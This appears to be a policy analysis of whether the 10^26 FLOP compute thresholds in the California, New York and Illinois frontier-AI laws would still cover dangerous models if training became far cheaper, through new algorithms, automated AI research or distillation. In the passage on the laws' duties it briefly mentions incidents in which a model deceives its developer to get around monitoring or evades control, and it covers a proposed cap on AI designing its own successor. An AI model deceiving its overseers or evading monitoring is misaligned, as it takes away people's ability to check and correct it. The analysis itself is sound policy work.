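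The essay concludes that human-level AI is unlikely to be trainable with less than 1,000 times the compute of the best consumer graphics card, so more efficient algorithms are unlikely to make compute governance irrelevant. The second claim is too strong for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. An RTX 4090 running at full speed for a year performs about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP. A thousand times that is 2.6 × 10^24, still about 40 times below the threshold. The true requirement could be much higher, but the essay's argument does not show that it must be.

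Byrnes replied in the comments that his estimate depends mainly on how much computing the brain does and only a little on how much data it needs. He also doubts that rich sensory experience explains human learning, since people who are both deaf and blind are about as capable as anyone else.

### Would a new approach arrive suddenly?

Byrnes expects very little warning before superintelligence. He thinks that once a brain-like method does anything impressive, getting there will take zero to 30 person-years of further research and at most about two calendar years. He sees no obvious obstacle, because training runs would be small and quick, and researchers who got stuck could consult some 100,000 neuroscience papers.

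Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputes this in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. Greenblatt argues that developers will have an inefficient version of a new method before an efficient one, and will run it on the biggest cluster available because it will already be useful there. Greenblatt expects AI running on a big cluster to be able to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Getting from a method that needs 1,000 times more compute than a brain uses in a lifetime to one as efficient as the brain would also take a while. Developers could also combine the new method with language models, which would spread the gains out further over time.

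Greenblatt's account fits the history of language models better. The core ideas behind these models would fit in a 30-page guide, as Greenblatt says, but turning those ideas into today's models took years. If the next approach develops the same way, its first powerful versions will come from very large training runs, which a compute threshold would cover, and versions that are cheap to train will come later.

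Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs with great commercial value are rare, but points out that people overlooked wheels on suitcases for a long time. He also mentions causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework. A new kind of AI could go unnoticed in the same way. Byrnes expects language models to be no more than everyday tools in the search for it.

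### AI that does the research

If AI took over AI research, ordinary improvements might come fast enough to cause a large drop in training costs without a new kind of algorithm. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that soon after AI can replace any remote worker at a leading AI company, the company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Those automated researchers would find better algorithms, which would let the same chips run more or better researchers. A software intelligence explosion happens if this loop keeps accelerating without new hardware.

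Whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Economists describe this with *r*, the returns to research. Each time the total research ever done doubles, efficiency rises by a factor of 2^r. Suppose AI does all the research using a fixed stock of chips, and the amount it does each month grows in proportion to efficiency. Then each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

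The table shows what this simple model implies if the first doubling takes 3.6 months, the pace of a 10x yearly gain.

| Returns to research (r) | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time to 10,000x | Time to 100,000x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 14 years | 27 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 4.0 years | 5.0 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 1.0 year | 1.0 year |

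A sudden drop therefore needs either an *r* of around 2 or a large jump in speed at the moment of automation. Eth and Davidson expect such a jump because automation would add so many researchers. The model stops being realistic in the bottom row, where the last tenfold gain takes only a few days, less time than a large training run.

Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho explains that they may be too low or too high. Many assume that efficiency improves 3x a year, and a rate of 10x would raise them several-fold. But they also attribute all of the improvement to research, although some came from using existing methods at larger scale, a gain that automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would not get. Ho came to think an explosion less likely but did not rule it out. In an earlier article listed by Epoch AI, Ho and Parker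 Whitfill warned that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and called for experiments.

Full automation has not happened yet, but AI is taking on longer tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, reports that the best models could complete tasks that take a person about 30 seconds half the time in 2022. That length rose to 40 minutes in 2024 and about 12 hours by the spring of 2026. Epoch AI reports that people working on the coding tool Codex at OpenAI completed very demanding pieces of code on about 2 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and 8 percent a year later.

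### Time and compute for experiments

Eth and Davidson see two main obstacles to an explosion. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments automated researchers can run, and training each new generation of AI can take months. If a generation takes three months, four fit in a year, and each would have to be 10 times as efficient as the last to reach 10,000x, or 18 times to reach 100,000x. If a generation takes one month, each would have to be only 2.2 or 2.6 times as efficient as the last. Eth and Davidson expect efficiency gains to shorten both training and experiments, which would loosen these limits as progress continued.

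Important experiments have often used little compute. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, and added up the compute for the experiments in each original paper. The Transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, which would cost about $40 at Clark's 2024 price. Nine of the 36 needed almost no operations, because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently. About half would have been possible under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, or on eight H100s.

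Barnett's results also suggest that discovery may not stay cheap. Among innovations that used a meaningful amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5x a year. If that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP, or about $1 million at Clark's price. Barnett's totals also leave out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. Those tests matter because many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to an OpenAI researcher quoted in Ho's essay.

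So a small group could plausibly discover an important method, and a company with many automated researchers could run a vast number of small experiments. But Barnett did not measure how much each innovation improved efficiency, so the catalogue cannot show that anyone could find a 10,000x improvement this way.

Scale-dependence also makes a breakthrough less useful to small developers once it has been discovered. Suppose a method gives a 100,000x efficiency gain at 10^26 FLOP but loses its advantage at smaller budgets as quickly as the Transformer did. A developer using 10^21 FLOP would gain only a little over 1,000x. Matching an old 10^26 FLOP model would take about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 4,000x less compute and would cost around $26,000 at Clark's price. That run would still be far below the threshold.

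Scale dependence could also make future breakthroughs larger. In its notes on scale-dependent algorithms, Forethought suggests that some methods become worth using only at very large compute budgets, so each increase in compute may make new methods useful. If an intelligence explosion began when training runs had reached 10^32 FLOP, it might produce many methods that are useless at 10^27 FLOP. Past rates of progress would then be a poor guide to the rate during the explosion, and could be either too high or too low.

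### Dividing the work

A million automated researchers help only if they can do different things at the same time. Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that the usual models leave this out. They assume that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell's example is a robot factory, which could not double its productivity in ten minutes even if every engineer alive joined the team. The engineers would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, and several of these steps have to happen in order.

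Trammell therefore adds a limit to the model:

effective research = the smaller of (available research effort, effort that can usefully work in parallel)

In AI research, part of the limit comes from the experiments, because each step of a training run depends on the previous one. More chips allow more runs at once but do not make each run finish sooner. The rest comes from coordination, because researchers have to combine what they learn and avoid repeating each other's work, which is harder if they all think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

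The outcome depends on how quickly the limit rises. If methods for dividing up research improve at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the limit makes no difference. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve even more slowly, automation raises the rate of progress once, and the rate then stays steady. Even a delay would affect whether training costs could drop this much within a single year.

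Trammell does not claim that the limit will prevent or even delay an explosion. Copies of an AI can share code, results and memory instantly, so automation might raise the limit a lot at once. AI researchers might also get better at choosing what to work on, which would speed up progress even if their number stayed the same. Nobody has measured how fast the limit rises. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to see when extra agents stop helping.

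### Precedents and probabilities

Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000x efficiency gain for language models. This is the closest historical match in size, but it built up over 11 years, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute much of it to the growth of compute. The largest jumps from a single idea have been closer to 10x or 50x.

Over short periods, efficiency has occasionally improved fast enough to produce a gain of this size if the pace had lasted a year. Eth and Davidson cite an OpenAI analysis in which the efficiency of training AI to play the video game Dota doubled every 25 days, which would compound to nearly 25,000x over a year. But the analysis was rough, covered a short period and concerned one game, where researchers may simply have been fixing an inefficient early version. Eth and Davidson also cite a broader study of algorithms, many of them outside AI. For problems with very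 large datasets, about a quarter of the algorithm families improved fast enough to double in efficiency in less than a year on average, while close to half hardly improved at all. Very large gains over decades are therefore fairly common in computing, but these averages do not show how often such gains come in a single jump.

Ho gives the most directly relevant probability in a footnote to an essay for Epoch AI. If AI research is automated, Ho sees "something like a 15% chance" of five orders of magnitude of progress in algorithms and data in one year, which would be a 100,000x gain in training efficiency. Ho gives no figure for a gain of at least 10,000x, but under the same condition it must be at least as likely.

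This probability is conditional on full automation. Someone who thought there was an even chance of full automation by 2030, for example, would put the probability of automation by then, followed by a 100,000x year, at about 7 percent. This excludes any chance of a breakthrough without automation, such as the one Byrnes expects.

In 2023, Byrnes gave a 75 percent chance that one gaming computer of that year could run human-level AI at human speed, and an 85 percent chance that a 2033 gaming computer could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster. Both estimates assume that people have already known how to build such AI for about three years. He stood by them in 2024. He is confident that very cheap AI is possible, but these estimates are about running the AI and don't include a probability that training costs will collapse in any particular year.

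## Which models the California, New York and Illinois laws would still cover

The three state laws all set a threshold of 10^26 operations, but a model's training compute does not always determine which duties apply. Depending on how each law defines its terms, a developer that has crossed the threshold once may still have some duties when it later trains models below it. Those definitions also determine what the laws would still cover once training takes less compute.

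California enacted SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. So does Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois delays two of its main duties until 2028.

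### What counts toward the 10^26 operations

All three laws define a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A highly specialised model, such as one trained only on protein sequences, is probably outside the laws however much compute it used. California defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and New York and Illinois use the same test.

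The definition of a frontier model depends on the compute used to train it, so a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP remains a frontier model permanently. If a better method later lets a student train an equally capable model on one server, the student's model will not be a frontier model.

Compute used in later training is added to a model's total. If a laboratory improves its 2 × 10^26 FLOP model with a new method that takes another 10^22 FLOP, the improved version is a frontier model because the original run still counts. If the laboratory instead uses the new method to train an equally capable model from scratch with 10^22 FLOP, that model is far below the threshold. A model based on the kind of brain-like algorithm Byrnes expects would be trained from scratch.

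The rule is less clear when one company builds on another's model. In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (2025), Justin Curl, a law student who advises New Mexico's attorney general on technology, gives the example of Airbnb, which makes heavy use of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. If the compute for a Qwen model's original training counts, he argues, Airbnb might become a frontier developer just by adapting the model for customer service. Alibaba has not disclosed that compute, so neither Airbnb nor a regulator could easily find out how much was used.

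The definition of a frontier developer suggests the opposite. In California and New York, a frontier developer must have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. Airbnb would have used only a tiny part of the total, so its adapted model could be a frontier model even though Airbnb is not a frontier developer and does not have to report on it. Illinois's shorter definition is less explicit.

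None of the three laws mentions distillation. They count the compute used for the original training run and later modifications to the same model, so a teacher model's compute does not seem to count toward its student. Curl warns that a company could train a large teacher and release only a small student with frontier capabilities. If training the teacher took more than 10^26 FLOP, the company would still have duties concerning its internal use of the teacher, but the laws would not cover the student that customers use.

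### The distillation rule that New York dropped

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered distilled models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted if its own compute cost was above $5 million.

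In March 2026 the state repealed this text and replaced it with definitions almost identical to California's. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no rule for distilled models and no cost test.

The old distillation rule would have helped little if training costs fell sharply. It measured cost by the cloud price of the final training run. At Clark's 2024 price, without his allowance for failed runs, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. If chip prices have since halved, it now buys about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The rule would have reached some distilled models between that level and 10^26 FLOP, but none near 10^22.

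The 2025 version placed duties only on developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company that only distilled other companies' models would have needed nearly 20 runs at just over $5 million each to reach that sum.

Removing the cost test, however, made the law more durable. On the same assumptions, a 10^26 FLOP training run cost about $69 million in 2024 and costs about $35 million at the end of 2026. To exceed the $100 million threshold, a developer would now have to use about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and this figure would keep rising as chips became cheaper.

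### Duties at each tier

Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or begun to train one, is a frontier developer and has a few basic duties. A large frontier developer, meaning one that together with its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, has many more. The revenue can come from any business, but a company that has never started a training run above 10^26 FLOP has no duties under any of the three laws, whatever its revenue.

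The final amendments narrowed California's bill. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that they raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. The legislature also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

Most duties concern catastrophic risk. The laws define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

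| Duty | Who owes it | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework for frontier models | Large frontier developers | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Publish a basic report when releasing a frontier model | All frontier developers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments to that report | Large frontier developers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
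| Send the state regular summaries of risks from using frontier models internally | Large frontier developers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents involving frontier models | All frontier developers | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Avoid false statements about catastrophic risk from frontier models | All frontier developers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers | Yes, for any foundation model | No | Yes, for frontier models |
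| File a disclosure statement and help pay for the law's administration | Large frontier developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Large frontier developers | No | No | From 2028 |

The basic report covers facts such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses. A safety framework is much longer and describes how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model, protects it from theft and manages the risks of using it internally. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control that injures someone and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

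Nearly all of these duties concern only a developer's frontier models. California and Illinois encourage, but do not require, frontier developers to report incidents involving smaller models. In all three states, the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers only frontier models.

A few duties depend on a company's status as a large frontier developer. Such a company must have a framework, pay its share of administrative costs in New York and Illinois, and hire an auditor in Illinois, even if it has not trained a frontier model recently. These duties have little effect on smaller models, because the framework applies to "the large frontier developer's frontier models" and the Illinois auditor checks compliance with the rules on the framework and related reports. A company could promise to apply its framework to smaller models too, but a state might struggle to enforce the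 promise because the laws define the framework in terms of risks from frontier models.

California's whistleblower protections are the clearest exception. SB 53 puts them in the Labor Code and separately defines catastrophic risk there by reference to a frontier developer's *foundation* models, so the protections extend to the developer's smaller models. Illinois has similar protections but defines the risk by reference to frontier models. New York's final law has no whistleblower provisions, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes.

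### If training costs fall slowly

The table starts with a capability that requires 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026 and shows how much compute it would require over the next three years at efficiency gains of 3x and 10x a year. The costs start from roughly $50 million for 10^26 FLOP and assume that computing also becomes 1.3x cheaper each year.

| Years from now | FLOP needed at 3x a year | Cost | FLOP needed at 10x a year | Cost |
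|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $50 million | 10^26 | $50 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | $13 million | 10^25 | $3.8 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $3.3 million | 10^24 | $300,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $840,000 | 10^23 | $23,000 |

If training efficiency improves 3x a year, then after three years a developer would need about a twenty-seventh of the compute to match a model trained at the 10^26 FLOP threshold today. At 10x a year, it would need a thousandth, and many small companies could afford the training run. None of the three laws would cover a new model with this capability unless its developer used far more compute than necessary. Models already trained above 10^26 FLOP would still be frontier models under the laws.

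Efficiency gains reduce the compute needed to match a given model, but growing budgets at the leading companies increase the compute used to train the largest models. If efficiency improves 3x a year, matching a 10^27 FLOP model takes more than 10^26 FLOP for 2.1 years after it is trained, or for one year if efficiency improves 10x a year. If the largest runs keep growing 5x a year, the largest run two years later uses 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP, and matching that model takes more than 10^26 FLOP for 5.0 years at 3x, or 2.4 years at 10x.

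The newest capabilities would therefore stay within the laws for longer as budgets grew. Larger budgets would not do the same for a particular dangerous ability, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. Once one model has the ability, the compute needed to reproduce it keeps falling, however large the leading companies' next runs are.

Larger budgets also bring more models above the threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is the source of the usual projection of about 30 models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The count starts with xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025.

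To make the forecast, Epoch AI first projected the compute of the largest training run in each year from spending on hardware, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then projected how many notable models developers would publish and spread them below the largest run in roughly the same pattern as since 2010. Counting the models above 10^26 FLOP gave these cumulative totals:

| By the start of | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
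|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the median scenario, the compute of the largest run grows 4.6x a year, and its hardware costs $200 billion by 2030. In the conservative scenario, investment stops growing once companies finish the clusters they were already building, the largest of which costs about $30 billion. The aggressive scenario includes a $1 trillion cluster and much more competition near the frontier. In the forecast, the average notable model is trained with about 10^26 FLOP by 2030.

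The number of reports that states would receive could differ from these totals, because Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model, whereas a state law could require a new report for each substantially modified version of a frontier model. The forecast also includes models from around the world, and one company may train many of them, so it doesn't show how many companies would have duties.

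A bigger limitation is that the forecast does not model how algorithmic progress affects the amount of compute developers use, because Epoch AI saw too little evidence to estimate this. The number of models above the threshold could grow as projected if companies use efficiency gains to build better models, as they usually have, but it would grow more slowly if more of them choose smaller training runs, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

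If the median projection is right, the laws would cover far more models in 2030 than in 2027 and still miss new models as capable as today's frontier models. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, a model trained at the threshold three years from now would be as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP to train today. At 10x a year, it would be as capable as one that takes 10^29 FLOP.

### If training costs fall suddenly

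If the compute needed for a given capability fell 10,000x, developers could reach any capability that previously took up to 10^30 FLOP without crossing the laws' threshold of 10^26 FLOP. They could match every model that companies have trained so far without training one the laws cover. A developer's duties would then depend on what it had trained before and how much compute it used for its next model.

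| Developer | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory that has crossed 10^26 and now trains at 10^22 | Whistleblower protections cover the new model. Other duties continue for old frontier models. | Duties continue for old frontier models only. | Duties probably continue for old frontier models only. |
| The same laboratory using the new method just above 10^26 | All duties | All duties | All duties, with the framework and audit from 2028 |
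| Start-up that has only trained at 10^22 | None | None | None |
| University group that has only trained at 10^22 | None | None | None |

The large laboratory would still be a frontier developer in California and New York after moving to runs of 10^22 FLOP, because those laws define the term as someone who "has trained" a frontier model. Illinois refers to a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model, so a company could argue that it loses the status when it stops training at that scale. But the Illinois law also requires frontier developers to publish reports when they release models and to report later incidents, and these duties would make little sense if the status ended with the training run.

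Even if the laboratory keeps its status, very few of the rules apply to the new model. If the laboratory trained the model from scratch, it could release the model in any of the three states without a transparency report or a summary of its risks, and it would not have to report a critical safety incident involving the model. It could also mislead the public about the model's catastrophic risks without breaching these laws' ban on false statements, though other laws might apply.

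California law would still give the laboratory's safety staff some protection. Suppose an employee responsible for assessing serious risks finds that the new model can give expert help with a biological weapon. If the employee reasonably believes that this poses a specific and substantial danger to the public, the laboratory may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. A large frontier developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such warnings and send the employee monthly updates on its investigation. The state could first learn of the model from an employee's report, but SB 53 would not then require the laboratory to publish anything about it.

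Illinois's AI-specific protections would not cover this warning, because the model is below the threshold. The state's general whistleblower law would still help, since it protects employees who warn a supervisor in good faith about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

The laboratory's other duties would lose their effect as it replaced its old products. New York and Illinois require a disclosure statement only from a large frontier developer that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. Once the laboratory had retired its last frontier model, it would no longer need to file one. California would still require it to have a safety framework, but the framework would not apply to any model in use.

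If the same laboratory uses the new method for a training run above 10^26 FLOP, all three laws apply in full. They cover the laboratory as soon as it starts the run, because each law's definition includes developers who have only begun training. The laboratory would have to report on risks from internal use even if it never released the model. This reporting could matter a great deal, because the model might be as capable as one that would have taken more than 10^30 FLOP to train with the old method.

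The laboratory could stay below the laws' 10^26 FLOP threshold by stopping at 9 × 10^25 FLOP. With the scaling exponent that Gundlach and colleagues measured for the Transformer, using 10 percent less compute raises the reducible part of a model's loss by only about 1 percent, though a new method might scale differently. Today, a company planning a 10^27 FLOP run would have to cut its compute by more than 90 percent to fall below the threshold. After a sudden drop in the compute needed to reach a given capability, it could stay below the threshold and still train a model far better than any that exists now.

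The start-up that trained its model with 10^22 FLOP has never trained a frontier model and is not trying to, so it has no duties in any of the three states. Earning more than $500 million from its model would not make it a large frontier developer, because only a frontier developer can be one. It could increase its training compute a thousandfold, to 10^25 FLOP, and remain outside the laws.

Even a subsidiary of a large laboratory might fall outside the laws. They combine the revenue of affiliated companies, but they do not treat a company as a frontier developer merely because its affiliate is one. A laboratory could therefore try to move its low-compute models into a subsidiary, which might escape even California's whistleblower rules. New York and Illinois might be able to prevent this because both define a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert, which California's SB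 53 does not.

**The university group at 10^22 FLOP** has no duties, for the same reason as the start-up. New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state for academic research, along with Empire AI, a research consortium. These exemptions would matter only if an institution trained above 10^26 FLOP, which it wouldn't need to do after a large drop in the compute required.

The California and Illinois laws have no exemption for universities, though the Illinois law probably doesn't cover state universities, because its definition of a person includes only nongovernmental organisations. A private university that crossed the threshold in either state would be a frontier developer. It would be a large frontier developer if its total revenue was above $500 million, even if none of that revenue came from AI.

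The outcome for the start-up and the university is the same after a 100,000x drop, because a run that falls to 10^21 FLOP is just further below the threshold. It would make little difference if scale-dependence made the drop smaller at low budgets. In the earlier example, the run was still about 4,000 times below the threshold.

### Changing the definitions

The California legislature knew about this weakness before it passed SB 53. In its April 2025 comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), LawAI warned that distillation and better algorithms could make compute thresholds obsolete. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the legislature removed that power and replaced it with a yearly report from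 the Department of Technology.

By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must review how the statute defines a frontier model and both tiers of developer, and recommend any changes. Its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page shows that it accepted public comments until June 1, 2026. Section 22757.14 allows the department only to send recommendations to the legislature, not to update the definition itself, as Curl describes it doing. The 10^26 figure therefore stays in force until lawmakers pass a bill changing it.

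The department's instructions may also discourage it from lowering the threshold. It must consider whether "frontier model" applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and it must align with a federal definition where this fits the law's purposes. As the largest runs grow, following the frontier means raising the threshold. A cheap model that matches last year's best is behind the frontier, even if last year's best was dangerous. SB 53's findings leave such models to possible future legislation.

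No single compute threshold can both limit the number of models regulators must consider and keep covering the same capabilities as training becomes more efficient. Epoch AI projected that more than 100 models would exceed 10^27 FLOP by 2030, about half as many as would exceed 10^26. Raising the threshold tenfold would therefore reduce the number of models covered, but models with a given capability would fall below the threshold 2.1 years earlier if efficiency triples each year, or one year earlier if it grows tenfold. Lowering the threshold to 10^23 FLOP would cover capabilities for longer but include more models. At least 324 models were probably already above that level in May 2025, most of them trained with ordinary methods, and a 10^22 FLOP model would still not be covered.

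New York and Illinois also leave changes to the compute threshold to their legislatures. New York's new AI office, part of the Department of Financial Services, can make rules to implement the RAISE Act and consider additional reporting requirements. But it has no express power to change the threshold, and the law applies only to frontier models. The office's yearly reports, which may recommend changes to the law, begin in 2028, and Illinois's equivalent reports begin in 2029.

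California legislators can next introduce bills on or after December 7, 2026. On November 18, Governor Newsom released an expert panel's proposals for stronger rules. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) lists independent testing, emergency shutdowns and a 48-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but does not mention a new compute threshold. If the legislature kept the existing definition for these duties, they would not cover a powerful 10^22 FLOP model either.

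Another proposal would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, which Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes as AI designing its own successor without human input. Such a cap might slow the automated research that could suddenly make training much cheaper. It would work only if California could identify the companies doing that research, and it would not directly affect a breakthrough by human researchers.

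Recent legislation indicates how long an amendment would take. SB 53 took almost nine months from its introduction on January 7, 2025 to its enactment, then three more to take effect. New York can move faster when the governor and legislature already agree. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, they introduced the agreed changes to the RAISE Act on January 6, 2026, and the governor signed them on March 27. But the revised law does not take effect until January 1, 2027. In Illinois, the legislature finished work on SB 315 by May 29, 2026, seven months before it takes effect, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

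An amendment might therefore take about a year to pass and come into force. During that year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 3 to 10 even without a breakthrough, so a threshold based on the evidence at the start would be too high by the time it took effect. If the compute needed dropped suddenly, a developer with a single eight-chip server could finish about 20 training runs of 10^22 FLOP within the year. A lower threshold could cover those models retroactively, because the definition is based on how much compute was used to train a model. But under the current wording, their developers would have to publish a transparency report only when they next released a new or substantially modified model.

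## Enforcing a state law against many small developers

Suppose the compute needed to train a model of a given capability fell by a factor of 10,000, and a legislature responded by lowering its threshold to 10^21 FLOP. The law would then cover a new model trained with 10^22 FLOP, but the state would still have to find the developer and make them comply. How hard that is depends on how many people could train such models and who they are.

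### Who gains from cheaper training

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from a developer's budget in dollars. The price of chips determines how many operations the budget buys, and algorithmic efficiency determines how good a model those operations produce. An improvement in either has two effects:

- The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford to reach it.
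- The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model than before.

The model follows three groups: large investors who push the frontier forward, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or small research groups. It assumes that each group's spending stays constant, that everyone receives new methods at the same time, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. Under these assumptions, large investors reach every new capability first, and the others follow in order of budget. Large investors can stay ahead because each new method also improves their own models.

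The table applies the model to a 10,000x drop, using illustrative budgets and the earlier rough price of $50 million for 10^26 FLOP.

| Developer | Budget | FLOP it buys | Equivalent with the old method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | $500 million | 10^27 | 10^31 |
| Mid-sized company | $500,000 | 10^24 | 10^28 |
| Individual or small group | $5,000 | 10^22 | 10^26 |

Before the drop, only the laboratory could train a model with capabilities that then required 10^26 FLOP. All three can now train such a model, although the laboratory still has 100,000 times as much effective compute as the individual.

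A sudden drop also removes most of the delay between the groups. If efficiency improved steadily by 10x a year, the mid-sized company could match a 10^26 FLOP model after two years and the individual after four. At 3x a year, it would take them 4.2 and 8.4 years. According to Pilz and colleagues, the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious users is crucial because society can use it to prepare defences and rules. After a sudden drop, existing capabilities would spread as fast as the new method did. Governments would still have time to prepare only for capabilities that remained out of reach of small budgets.

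The prediction that the laboratory stays ahead fails if extra compute stops making models more useful. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy by the early 2000s, and better models have made little practical difference since. If general ability levelled off at the equivalent of 10^28 FLOP, the laboratory and the mid-sized company would have equally good models. Even if general ability kept rising, further gains could stop mattering for a single dangerous task. Someone who wants help with a known pathogen only needs a model that is good enough for that job.

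A ceiling would weaken one of the main defences that Pilz and colleagues propose, in which leading developers use their stronger models to detect and block attacks made with weaker ones. Near the ceiling, the leaders' remaining advantage would be the ability to run more copies. In some fields, even a large lead might not help the defender. For example, a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model.

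The cheap new method might also not reach every developer at once. The paper's longer version, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), notes that OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Advances now spread mainly when employees change companies. If a laboratory discovered the method and kept it secret, the state would at first have only one large company to supervise. If a small group discovered it, the group might reach new capabilities before the laboratories, and a regulator who watched only the laboratories would miss those capabilities.

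### What enforcement relies on now

The states have designed their enforcement for a few large companies with offices, employees and paying customers. New York has the most developed system. Its new AI office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), implements the RAISE Act. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports that large frontier developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register through a new state portal by January 1, 2027.

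New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires large frontier developers to file a statement with their names, principal address, New York offices and three contacts. Privately held companies must also name everyone who owns 5 percent or more. Developers must renew the statement at least every two years, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

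The attorney general enforces the other main duties in court. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026), a large frontier developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to publish a required document or report an incident, making a prohibited false statement, and breaking the company's own safety framework. The act gives private citizens no right to sue.

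On November 17, 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit to lead this work. According to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), the unit will also give technical help to investigations elsewhere in the office. Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) describes it as apparently the first state enforcement team devoted solely to AI. In late November, the office was still hiring lawyers for it.

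The law firm Jones Walker notes that California gives oversight to its Office of Emergency Services. The technology blog TensorFeed reports that the state attorney general enforces SB 53 and that the penalty is $1 million per violation.

New York has budgeted $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to implement the RAISE Act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. This would be about $1 million per developer if the law covered ten developers, but $1,040 if it covered 10,000, less than the cost of some of the training runs the state would be checking. A new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will help DIGIT review safety frameworks, but only large frontier developers have to write them.

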